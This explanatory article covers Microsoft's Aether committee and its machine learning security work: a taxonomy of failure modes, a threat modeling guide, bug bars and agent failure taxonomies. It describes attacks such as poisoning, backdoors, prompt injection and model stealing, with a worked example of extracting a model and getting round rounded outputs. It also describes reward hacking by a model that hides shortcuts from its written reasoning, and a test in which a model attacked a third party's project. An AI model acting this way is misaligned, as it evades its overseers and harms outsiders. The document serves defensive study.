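# Microsoft's Aether Committee and the security of machine learning: failure modes, threat modeling and attack testing

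## Aether's security workstream and the documents it helped produce

Aether is an internal committee that advises Microsoft's leadership on developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. In 2019, people in and around its security workstream helped write three linked documents about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its behavior from examples instead of hand-written rules. The documents are a taxonomy of the ways such systems fail, a guide to working out how someone might attack them, and a "bug bar" for rating reported vulnerabilities. Microsoft followed them with a catalog of attackers' methods in 2020, and with a testing tool and a risk assessment framework in 2021. Aether's recorded role in this work ranges from full responsibility to none.

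### The committee

Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016, and it began work in 2017, according to *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website. In documents from 2019, the acronym stands for "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research", but Microsoft's later texts mostly expand it as "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research".

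Working groups, co-chaired by experts in each subject, do much of Aether's work. In 2020, Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* named six subjects: sensitive uses of AI, bias and fairness, intelligibility and explanation, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering best practices. The groups write guidance for product teams and sometimes build tools for them, such as FairLearn, which helps developers find and reduce bias in a model. Aether also runs what it calls Laser studies, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. Two of these examined the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 before their release, and the product teams received the guidance months before general availability.

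The review of sensitive uses is the best-documented case of a working group's idea becoming company practice. In 2017 an Aether group proposed special review before deployment for applications with a significant probability of causing serious physical or psychological injury, consequential damage to a person's legal position or life opportunities, or restrictions on human rights. Aether ran the reviews at first. The group took novel cases to the full committee, which sent unresolved questions to senior leadership with options and their trade-offs. The reviews led Microsoft to decline some customers' projects and limit others. In 2019 the program moved to the Office of Responsible AI, which Aether had helped form and which writes and administers the company-wide rules.

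ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* dates that office to 2018 and gives a less flattering reason for it: Aether was a non-binding body with "fairly vague principles" and no power to make or enforce policy. The declined projects suggest that Aether's advice carried more weight than this, but ITPro is right about its formal power. Microsoft's own teaching material on AI governance gives Aether an advisory role and leaves the final decision on the most sensitive matters to senior leadership. A security guide from Aether could therefore bind an engineer only once somebody with authority over engineering had adopted it.

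### What is known of the security workstream

Security was not among the six subjects Microsoft named in 2020. Public knowledge of Aether's security work comes from acknowledgments, a bibliography and a few biographies.

In their taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues thank members of Aether's "Security workstream" for feedback. In their guide, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), Marshall, Parikh and colleagues thank Raul Rojas and the "AETHER Security Engineering Workstream". They also pass on two of the workstream's recommendations, that Microsoft invest in research to build expertise in differential privacy and that it do the same for homomorphic encryption. Differential privacy is a family of methods that add calibrated noise so that an observer can learn very little about whether any one person's record was in the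 data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. The guide's bibliography also lists a team within the workstream that dealt with the provenance of data.

Emre Kiciman, a Microsoft researcher and co-author of the guide, was founding co-chair of an Aether working group on AI security from 2018 to 2021, according to *Distinguished AI Researcher and Causal Inference Pioneer*, a third-party biography on the course site Riseupp. No first-hand source for the dates has been found. Manoj Kumar, a security product manager at Microsoft, led an Aether group that wrote rules for detecting AI risks with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for flaws, according to *Manoj Kumar*, a speaker biography from the 2026 conference PlatformCon. The biography gives no date for this work.

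"Security workstream", "Security Engineering Workstream" and "working group on AI security" probably all refer to one body, although no public document equates them. The Engineering Practices for AI Working Group, presumably the "engineering best practices" group in the 2020 list, produced the threat modeling guide and the bug bar. The security workstream may have been part of that group, although Kiciman's title suggests it was separate.

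Aether still seems to be active. In February 2026 Harvard Medical School described Horvitz as the person who "founded and chairs" it, and his own site describes its current work as advising on frontier questions. However, the web version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2026 describes the company's AI governance at some length without mentioning Aether. There is no public record that the security workstream or the engineering practices group was active in 2025 or 2026, or that either was closed. The latest dated record is the end of Kiciman's term in 2021.

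Other parts of Microsoft have taken up machine learning security. By February 2026, the company was extending its general software security rules to cover concerns specific to AI (Microsoft, 2026). The transparency report mentions new threat modeling practices for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools.

### Training, querying and attacking a model

The documents presuppose some machine learning and some security engineering. A spam filter is enough to introduce both.

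To build a spam filter with machine learning, engineers collect many emails and label each as spam or legitimate. A training algorithm compares the model's answer for each email with the label and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. If f(x; θ) is the answer to email x under parameters θ, and y is the correct label, training looks for the θ that minimizes the average error between f(x; θ) and y over all the examples. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed. Querying the model means sending it a new email and getting back an answer, often with a confidence score such as 0.97. Many companies let customers query a model over the internet without giving them the model itself.

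An attacker can therefore target the filter in two main ways, through its training data and through queries. Adding mislabeled emails to the training data can shift θ, which is called poisoning. With queries, a spammer can reword a message until the filter lets it through, or record enough of the filter's answers to build a copy of it.

Security engineers sort such harms by three aims, which Siva Kumar and colleagues adapt to machine learning. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized parties can access the system's data, algorithm and model. *Integrity* means that only authorized parties can modify the system. *Availability* means that authorized parties can access the system when they need it. Stealing a copy of the filter breaches confidentiality, poisoning its training data breaches integrity, and knocking it offline breaches availability. The reworded spam message fits less well,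 because the spammer has modified only his own email and not the system. The taxonomy still classifies this kind of attack under integrity, which in effect treats correct answers as part of the system's integrity and goes beyond the stated definition.

They also separate attacks by what the attacker knows. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no access to the training data or source code and does not know the algorithm, but can send queries and observe the responses. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the algorithm or has access to the model's source code. This category includes both someone who knows only the type of model and someone who has the complete code. An attacker who has the training data but knows nothing about the algorithm fits neither definition. The distinction helps engineers judge who could mount an attack, because anyone with a customer account can try a black-box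 one.

Threat modeling means working out what an attacker could do to a product and what to do about it, usually before the product ships. Engineers typically draw a diagram of the system's components and data flows, then focus on where data pass from less trusted parts to more trusted ones. If the spam filter has a "report spam" button and the reports feed the next round of training, strangers can alter the training data. The team then has to decide how to detect a thousand of them reporting a competitor's newsletter on the same day.

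This practice is part of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the company's security requirements for building software. Marshall and colleagues wrote their guide to supplement the SDL's existing threat modeling. They insist that the older requirements come first, since an attacker who can break into the ordinary software beneath a model has little need for more sophisticated attacks.

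The bug bar is used at a later stage, when somebody reports a vulnerability in a finished product. It is a table that security responders use to assign the vulnerability a severity, such as "critical" or "important", which helps the company decide how urgently to react. Microsoft already had a bug bar for conventional software. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote the supplement for machine learning, which excludes accidents and covers only malicious acts that would lead to a security incident or a fix. The supplement's web page now also refers readers to a newer severity classification for AI systems from the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles vulnerability reports.

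### From the forerunner to the 2021 framework

On February 7, 2019, Microsoft announced a research paper, *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*. Some version of it must have existed earlier, because Smith and Harry Shum refer to it in *The Future Computed*, a 2018 Microsoft book. The paper covers only security engineering problems specific to AI, while acknowledging that these overlap with privacy and ethics, and is addressed to heads of security engineering across the industry. It aims to protect customers, and to protect algorithms and data from abuse, trolling and extraction. On the paper's download page, Microsoft (2024) calls it "early thinking" drawn from the company's experience of running AI services. The conclusion there is that some of the problems could be acted on immediately, while others were strategic and the whole industry had to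 address them early.

The paper adds two design aims to the traditional ones. *Resilience* means a system should recognize abnormal input and resist attempts to push it outside acceptable behavior. *Discretion* means it should protect the information it holds and share only what a task requires. Both address a gap shown by the earlier spam filter example. Access rules keep out unauthorized people, but they don't stop an authorized user from sending well-formed queries that mislead the model or extract private data from it. The announcement credits Microsoft's AI and Research group as a partner and does not mention Aether.

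Aether first appears in the record with the three documents, which are dated November 2019. Microsoft released them together that December, in collaboration with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The stated problem was that terms varied from one paper to the next, and Siva Kumar and colleagues counted more than 200 papers in two years on adversarial attacks alone. They had drafted the taxonomy in 2018 and revised it after trying it out with teams inside Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards bodies and governments. In its release post, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, Microsoft attributes the taxonomy's terms to joint work with Berkman Klein and describes the other two documents as building on those terms "through the work of" Aether.

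The people involved overlapped. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the taxonomy's lead author, also wrote the guide and the bug bar with Andrew Marshall, Jugal Parikh and Kiciman, and the taxonomy's acknowledgments thank Marshall and Parikh. The SDL gave the work its authority inside the company. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used the taxonomy to change its development process for the entire organization, so that engineers building machine learning systems had a threat model to work through before deployment and incident responders had a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. This is Microsoft's own account, and it includes no figures on how many teams complied.

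The later outputs involved groups beyond Aether. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which arranges attackers' methods by the stage of an attack. Microsoft released the testing tool Counterfit in May 2021 and, in December 2021, a framework that organizations can use to assess the security of their own AI systems. Microsoft lists Aether as one of several contributors to the framework, along with Azure Security and the Security Response Center.

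| Date of release | Output | Who made it | Aether's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | *Securing the Future of AI and ML at Microsoft* | Microsoft, including its AI and Research group | None in the announcement |
| December 2019 | Taxonomy of failure modes | Two authors at Microsoft, three at Harvard | Feedback from the security workstream |
| December 2019 | Threat modeling guide | Marshall, Parikh, Kiciman, Siva Kumar | Deliverable of the engineering practices group |
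| December 2019 | Bug bar for AI | The same four | Deliverable of the engineering practices group |
| October 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix | Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from 11 organizations | Named as one part of a wider program |
| May 2021 | Counterfit | Microsoft | None; the announcement credits other Microsoft initiatives |
| December 2021 | AI security risk assessment framework | Several Microsoft groups | One contributor among them |

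Microsoft's accounts of who did this work have changed over time. The Matrix announcement presents the taxonomy, the guide and the bug bar as lessons from a program in which the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team tests important systems and works with product teams and the Security Response Center, while Aether gives engineers guidance. In April 2025, Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* described the 2019 taxonomy and the Matrix as early steps in the work of the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's AI systems to find their weaknesses. Siva Kumar links the earlier work to that team, which he founded, according to his profile at NACD, an association of company directors.

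## Intentional and unintentional failures: the taxonomy of 17 failure modes

The 2019 taxonomy sorts failures by whether somebody is trying to cause them. In an *intentional failure*, an adversary tries to subvert the system to make it misclassify something, to infer private training data or to steal the underlying algorithm. In an *unintentional failure*, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Earlier taxonomies had treated attacks and accidents separately, and Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted to cover both in one taxonomy.

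"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" lists 11 intentional failures and six unintentional ones. For each attack, it names the security goal compromised and states whether the attack violates the "traditional technological notion" of access. For the unintentional failures, it lists only the safety of the system as compromised.

| No. | Failure mode | What happens | Compromises | Violates traditional access? |
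|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation attack | Attacker alters a query to get a desired response | Integrity | No |
| 2 | Poisoning attack | Attacker contaminates the training phase | Integrity | No |
| 3 | Model inversion | Attacker recovers private features through queries | Confidentiality | No |
| 4 | Membership inference | Attacker infers whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
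| 5 | Model stealing | Attacker rebuilds the model through queries | Confidentiality | No |
| 6 | Reprogramming | Attacker makes the system do a task its creator did not intend | Integrity, availability | No |
| 7 | Physical adversarial example | Attacker misleads the system with a physical object | Integrity | No |
| 8 | Malicious provider recovers data | Provider extracts a customer's training data from the customer's model | Confidentiality | Yes |
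| 9 | Supply chain attack | Attacker tampers with a model that others download | Integrity | Yes |
| 10 | Backdoor | Malicious provider builds in misbehavior that a secret trigger sets off | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
| 11 | Exploited software dependency | Attacker uses an ordinary software flaw beneath the model | All three aims | Yes |
| 12 | Reward hacking | System earns its stated reward without doing what its designers meant | Safety | n/a |
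| 13 | Side effects | System disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | Safety | n/a |
| 14 | Distributional shift | System cannot adapt when its environment changes | Safety | n/a |
| 15 | Natural adversarial example | System misreads an unaltered input that a search for hard cases turned up | Safety | n/a |
| 16 | Common corruption | System fails on tilted, zoomed or noisy images | Safety | n/a |
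| 17 | Incomplete testing | Developers did not test the system in realistic conditions | Safety | n/a |

When Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out the first version of their taxonomy inside and outside Microsoft, they often saw developers and lawyers translate a machine learning failure into a familiar software attack, such as data theft. That comparison is natural for model inversion, which does leak private data, but it is misleading because the attacker copies no files and only sends queries, as any customer does. The team therefore set out to show where machine learning failures differ from traditional ones, and the column on access serves that purpose. They give no figures from the trial and do not report whether two readers would put the same incident in the same category, which would be a harder test than whether readers understood the terms.

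### Attacks by authorized users

Seven of the 11 attacks do not involve unauthorized access in the traditional sense. In a perturbation attack, for example, the attacker alters an image on their own computer and submits it as a legitimate user would, without needing special privileges or bypassing any barrier.

The four "Yes" answers are less firm than the table suggests. In the original commentary, Siva Kumar and colleagues write that a malicious provider may or may not create an access problem, depending on the contract with the customer. They attach a similar caveat to backdoors, and they doubt that supply chain attacks map well onto existing law. They give an unqualified "Yes" only for the exploited software dependency, which they oddly attribute to a trusted party misusing access, although their example is an adversary who sends a corrupt image. Microsoft's web version keeps the answers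 but omits this commentary.

Tay is the best-known case of an attack by authorized users. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and trained it on its conversations with people. According to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), trolls exploited this feedback, and within 24 hours Tay was sharing racist comments and images and Microsoft had to withdraw it. The paper quotes a post from the time in which Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a critical oversight. The taxonomy lists Tay under poisoning. The attackers needed only a Twitter account, because Microsoft had built Tay to receive messages from anyone who had one.

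Whether this was an attack depends on what the users wanted. If people joking among themselves had sent the same messages, the training data and the result would have been identical, but there would have been no adversary. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, who included four of the taxonomy's five authors, had already raised this difficulty in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018). They asked when innocuous inputs to an open-ended system like Tay become malicious, and at what point such a system counts as damaged.

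### Tay and US computer crime law

Those questions matter because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. One provision covers people who obtain information by deliberately entering a computer without permission or exceeding their authorized access. Another covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causes damage. The statute defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of a computer system, its programs or its data.

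In 2020 the federal appeals courts disagreed about the access provision. Some held that breaching a website's terms of service could violate it. Others read it more narrowly and required the user to get around a technical barrier. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues considered eight kinds of attack under both readings, assuming a legitimate user of a paid service with terms based on Google's. On the narrow reading, only supply chain attacks and exploited software flaws violated the access provision. Poisoning of the kind used against Tay probably violated the damage provision instead, because it impairs the system's integrity.

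The US Supreme Court settled most of the disagreement a year later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used valid credentials to look up a license plate for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the provision covers people who take information from areas of a computer that are closed to them, not people who have improper motives for obtaining information otherwise available to them. It called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted and welcomed a narrow ruling. They argued that companies have more reason to build technical protections when they cannot rely on their terms of service, and that researchers then have less reason to fear testing those protections.

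Tay was open to its users, so they probably did not violate the access provision. Some doubt remains because the Court declined to decide whether only technology can restrict access or whether contracts and policies can too, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in its own *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Anyone who repeats the episode faces a greater risk under the damage provision. A prosecutor could compare a corrupted model to a corrupted file, which the Court gave as an example of technological harm. The defense could answer that Tay normally learned from users, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that the defendant intended damage.

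The taxonomy's terms don't always match those of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), as perturbation attacks show. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought prosecutors could argue that a doctored check, misread by a bank's software, was transmitted code that caused damage. The taxonomy then classified perturbation as an attack on integrity. In 2020, Siva Kumar's more careful analysis with Penney found that such an attack probably doesn't violate the CFAA, because the altered query doesn't impair the system. According to that analysis, a lawyer who applied the taxonomy's label to the CFAA would get the wrong answer.

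### Hard cases for the two definitions

"Formally correct but completely unsafe" describes reward hacking well. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If the reward captures the designers' intention badly, the system can score highly while doing something they did not want. For example, developers might want to discourage a model from taking shortcuts but penalize only the shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning. The model could then improve its score by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. "Completely unsafe" would be too strong for cutting corners in training, although hidden shortcuts would make the model harder to supervise.

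The definition also suits side effects, such as a robot that fetches a box as instructed but knocks over a vase on the way. It does not suit the other four. A model that misreads a foggy image has given a wrong answer, not a formally correct one. The same is true of the taxonomy's example of distributional shift, in which two agents trained to avoid lava in a simulation no longer avoided it after researchers moved it slightly. Incomplete testing is not an outcome but an omission by developers, which can lead to any of the other failures.

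"Formally correct" could mean simply that the software ran without a bug. The foggy image would then qualify, but so would most successful perturbation attacks, since in those the model also computes its answer as it was trained to. In practice, only the absence of an adversary distinguishes unintentional failures from intentional ones.

The cause therefore determines the category even when the error is the same. If somebody adds noise to an X-ray so that a model misreads the scan, the failure is a perturbation attack, but if the noise comes from a poor sensor, it is a common corruption. A security responder who has only the image may be unable to tell which it is, yet the distinction affects the response because Microsoft's bug bar excludes accidents. Natural adversarial examples are even harder to classify. Someone who searches for ordinary pictures that a filter misreads, and then uses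 one to get banned material through, is plainly an adversary but hasn't perturbed anything.

The distinction is still worth keeping because an attacker, unlike fog, looks for a model's weakest point and changes approach when engineers improve the model. Average performance on poor-quality images is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack.

The taxonomy has no separate entry for prompt injection, which became prominent with chatbots after 2019. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, informally describe it as input that makes an application built on a language model behave contrary to its designer's objectives. When the user types the input, the closest entry is reprogramming, which the taxonomy defines as a crafted query that diverts a system from its creator's intent. *Indirect* prompt injection fits reprogramming less well, because the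 instructions reach the model in material, such as a web page, that it reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The taxonomy's black-box attacker sends queries and observes responses, but an indirect attacker need not do either.

Lawyers disagree about it too. Albert and colleagues think one can reasonably argue that both kinds violate the CFAA, though they see room for narrower readings after *Van Buren*. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view of users who get past a model's filters, arguing that they seem to be misusing lawful access rather than entering a new area. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds a gap in the law for the indirect kind, because on a strict reading the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their access. Much depends on what counts as a separate "area" inside a language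 model. The misuse argument seems stronger when a user only extracts an answer the model would normally refuse to give than when the injection exposes another person's files.

The definitions fit even less well when the system itself does the harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a model acted harmfully against a real software project. The taxonomy's adversary acts on a machine learning system, but in this test the system was the attacker. The closest entry is "side effects". In its example of a robot knocking over a vase, however, the damage is incidental to the task, whereas a model may choose to attack a third party as a means of completing its task.

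The law on this point is also unsettled. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered an AI agent from Perplexity that shops on Amazon for its users. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This reasoning works when a user has asked for the action, but it leaves open whether a company could be liable when its agent breaks into a system without direct human instruction, a question Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish raise in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026).

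### Two examples checked against their sources

The taxonomy illustrates poisoning with a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It reports that researchers made 8% of the training data malicious, which changed the predicted dose by 75.06% for half of the patients. The figures match those of Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. At a 20% poisoning rate, the corresponding change was 139.31% for one type of model. The predictions were made on a research dataset, and no patient received the altered doses. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) describes a later warfarin experiment in which a poisoning rate of only 2% still had a significant effect on the predictions.

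The labels on the example are less accurate than the numbers. The taxonomy classifies it as an integrity attack, but Jagielski and colleagues studied only what they call availability attacks, which spoil predictions indiscriminately. The taxonomy also labels it black-box, but the main results appear to come from the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. Even the paper's separate black-box attacker knows the algorithm, which is enough to count as white-box under the taxonomy. An engineer who trusted the black-box label would overestimate what an attacker without inside knowledge had achieved.

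The other example, for adversarial objects in the physical world, is backwards. The taxonomy describes a 3D-printed rifle that an image recognition system classified as a turtle, but Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, printed a turtle that the system classified as a rifle. They photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photos, something else incorrect in 16 and a turtle in two.

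The direction matters for security because a turtle mistaken for a rifle causes a false alarm, whereas a rifle mistaken for a turtle gets a weapon past a scanner. The method might well work on a rifle too, because Athalye and colleagues chose the target labels at random, but none of the ten kinds of object they tested was a rifle. Microsoft's web version still contains the error.

### The taxonomies for AI agents

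In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team published a separate taxonomy for AI agents, which mainly divides failures into security and safety rather than intentional and unintentional. Microsoft defines security failures by the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures as those that affect the responsible implementation of AI, often by harming users or society. The taxonomy also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that agents make more likely or more serious. Harm that an agent does to outsiders can therefore count as a safety failure even if no adversary is identified.

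The team drew on its own testing of Microsoft's agents, reviews by other groups in the company and interviews with outside practitioners. In June 2026 it released version 2.0. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking and the second as based on 12 months of attacks on deployed agents. This slightly overstates the difference, since the first version already used some test results, but the second did rely more on experience and less on forecasts. The tests confirmed some predictions and refuted others. Testers most consistently exploited a weakness in human approval, the step at which a person is supposed to check what an agent is about to do.

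The announcement gives frequencies in words such as "very high", without the number of systems or attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Besides testing, the reasons for the revision were the rapid spread of open-source agent software, the arrival of agents that operate graphical interfaces, and the growth of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025.

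Version 2.0 adds seven categories:

- agentic supply chain compromise
- goal hijacking
- inter-agent trust escalation
- visual attacks on agents that use a computer's screen
- session context contamination
- abuse of MCP and plugins
- disclosure of an agent's capabilities or architecture

The supply chain category extends a 2019 entry on tampered models to include the plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions that an agent relies on. Six of the seven categories require an adversary. The exception is disclosure, which can happen when either an attacker or a curious person asks the agent how it works.

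## Trust boundaries and severity: the threat modeling guide and the bug bar

Siva Kumar and colleagues left defenses out of the taxonomy because the right ones depend on the system, and they referred engineers to the threat modeling guide instead. In it, Marshall and colleagues ask engineers to rethink trust boundaries, the lines data cross to enter more trusted parts of a system. Engineers commonly draw these lines around the running product, for instance where a web form passes a stranger's text to a database. Marshall and colleagues ask them to include the training data as well, and to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and whoever supplied them.

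Correcting a corrupted record in a database does not undo its effect on the parameters of a model that has already trained on it. The team has to identify the bad records, remove them and retrain the model, which the team can do only if it has kept track of where its data came from.

Marshall and colleagues also wanted the guide to let security engineers and data scientists, who typically have different skills, discuss these threats without learning each other's profession.

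### Reviewing a spam filter

The guide's three groups of review questions cover the training data, the harm a product could do to customers, and the suppliers and software the product depends on. A reviewer can try them on the spam filter described earlier, whose "report spam" button feeds the next round of training.

Marshall and colleagues ask who can contribute data, how the team would notice poisoning, and whether it could return to an earlier version of the model. They also ask how the team itself would attack its data sources to harm a competitor. For this filter, it could simply open some accounts and report the competitor's newsletter as spam. An alarm for sudden surges in reports is an obvious but weak defense. Newsletters reach all their subscribers at once, so honest complaints also come in bursts, and an attacker can spread a thousand reports over a hundred days. Checking whether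 each person who reports the newsletter received it would probably help more than counting reports.

The questions about harm include what it would take to make the service turn away legitimate users and what trolling would look like. A filter that hides a hospital's appointment letters could injure someone even though the software works normally. Another question is whether someone could use the model's answers to learn what was in its training data, which for this filter is other people's email.

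The team lists all its outside dependencies, such as a public collection of spam or an open-source library that unpacks attachments. It also lists the customers and partners who can query the model, who could include a spammer with a paid account. Marshall and colleagues admit there is a "gray area" around authenticated users who do inappropriate things, and they ask how quickly the team could revoke their access.

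### Eleven threats and their parallels

After the questions, the guide covers the taxonomy's 11 intentional failures. For each, Marshall and colleagues describe the attack, suggest mitigations, name a parallel in ordinary software and usually assign a severity. The table shows one or two of the mitigations for each.

| Threat | Suggested mitigation | Parallel in ordinary software | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
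| Perturbation | Training on adversarial examples | Remote elevation of privilege, or temporary denial of service | Critical or important, by variant |
| Poisoning | Daily checks for shifts in the data | Trojaned host, or authenticated denial of service | Critical if targeted, important if indiscriminate |
| Model inversion | Access control, limits on queries | Covert disclosure of information | Important; critical for sensitive data |
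| Membership inference | Differential privacy | Data privacy | None; a matter for privacy staff |
| Model stealing | Rounded confidence scores | Read-only tampering, or disclosure of valuable information | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |
| Reprogramming | Authentication, closing offenders' accounts | Abuse of a service | Important to critical |
| Physical adversarial example | Ordinary security practices | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
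| Malicious provider recovers data | Homomorphic encryption | Targeted disclosure of information | Important for personal data, otherwise moderate |
| Supply chain attack | Fewer outside models and datasets | App store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
| Backdoor | Training sensitive models in-house | Compromised software updates | Critical |
| Exploited software dependency | Existing SDL requirements | Compromised open-source component | Variable, up to critical |

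The parallels help a responder who knows conventional security but not machine learning, though some are strained. "Elevation of privilege" normally means that an attacker gains rights on a system. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation attack does not necessarily do this, but they still use the parallel because, they argue, the attacker now controls the model. A spammer who gets one message past a filter controls only one of the model's answers. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, which covers conventional software, reserves the "critical" level for servers for network worms and cases where an attacker unavoidably takes over the machine. If a company gave every evasive spam message the same rating, the rating would soon stop being useful.

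### Stealing a model through its answers

One form of model stealing in the guide, "equation solving", works on models that return probabilities. Suppose a spam filter uses two features of an email, x₁ and x₂, and computes

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

It then converts z into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is a logistic model with weights 2 and −1 and intercept 0.5. The attacker knows the type of model but not these three numbers.

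Taking the log-odds of an answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), reverses the conversion and gives z. Three queries are then enough:

- At (0, 0) the model returns 0.622. The log-odds are 0.5, which is the intercept.
- At (1, 0) it returns 0.924. The log-odds are 2.5, and subtracting the intercept gives the first weight, 2.
- At (0, 1) it returns 0.378. The log-odds are −0.5, and subtracting the intercept gives the second weight, −1.

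An attacker can recover a logistic model with n features exactly from n + 1 well-chosen queries if the answers are unrounded, because the model has n + 1 unknown numbers. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which researchers recovered a credit risk model from the company BigML with 1,150 queries in 10 minutes.

Marshall and colleagues recommend rounding the answers, since most customers do not need several decimal places. With one decimal place, the filter returns 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the same calculation gives weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and an intercept of about 0.41. These numbers are noticeably wrong, but if both features are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the filter blocks any email scoring above 0.5, the copy still disagrees with the original on only about 0.6% of emails.

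A patient attacker can do better by raising x₁ in small steps to find the point where the rounded answer changes from 0.6 to 0.7. The true probability there is 0.65, which again gives the attacker an exact equation. With a few such points, the attacker can recover all three numbers as precisely as they like, provided the features can vary continuously. Rounding therefore doesn't prevent an attacker from stealing this model, but it does force them to make more queries, so it works best alongside a limit on queries.

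### The bug bar and its successor

In the bug bar, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) list nine threats instead of 11. They omit exploited software dependencies, which the conventional bug bar covers, and combine a malicious provider recovering data and a malicious provider planting a backdoor into one entry. The bug bar excludes accidents, so it has no entry for reward hacking or a misread foggy image.

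The public bug bar page has no severity ratings, even though it is meant to help people assign them. It probably had them once, because Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the bug bar gave each vulnerability a rating such as critical or important. No older copy has been found to confirm this.

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) launched its newer classification in August 2023 with three categories, according to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). "Inference manipulation" covered attacks on individual answers, "model manipulation" covered poisoning, and "inferential information disclosure" covered attempts to deduce private data or the model itself from the model's answers. Attacks that affected only the attacker were out of scope. Researchers who reported poisoning had to show that it affected the final model.

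Severity now depends mainly on what an attack achieves. In the version available in June 2026, Microsoft rates prompt injection and perturbation as "critical" if they let an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating is "important". The evasive spam message neither steals data nor performs privileged actions, so it meets the criteria for neither rating, whereas the 2019 guide would have called it critical. That guide rated model theft "important" at most, but it is now "critical" if the model's weights are confidential.

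Microsoft has also dropped the model manipulation category. In late 2024 it was offering outside researchers up to $30,000 for such vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistant. It removed them from the awards in September 2025 to match the MSRC classification, according to the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*. Microsoft does not explain the change, but one possible reason is that outsiders can seldom prove that they affected a finished model. Poisoning, the threat that the guide ranked highest, no longer has its own category, though reports of it can still fall under conventional categories such as tampering, or Microsoft can classify them at its discretion.

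Some accidents can now be reported to the MSRC. It accepts reports of harmful AI-generated content, including content that results from a malfunction, but does not rate their severity. The categories include hate speech and unfair treatment of demographic groups, but they would not cover the taxonomy's example of a robot that knocks over a vase.

### Claims of adoption

The two versions of the taxonomy differ on how widely the guide was used inside Microsoft. According to the original text, all engineers building machine learning systems "now have a threat model". The web version claims only that data scientists and security engineers share a common language, which helps them do threat modeling more effectively.

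The difference may be smaller than it looks. In the original, the words "threat model" appear to be a link, and a later passage calls the guide "the threat model document". The sentence may therefore mean only that every engineer had access to the guide. In 2026 SecurityBrief Asia reported that Microsoft had trained thousands of engineers and product managers on subjects including threat modeling for AI agents. This is better evidence of effort, but it doesn't show what they did after the training.

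### How serious is poisoning?

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because there were no standard ways to detect or stop it and many teams trained on public datasets that no one had checked. They did not base this judgment on the number of attacks.

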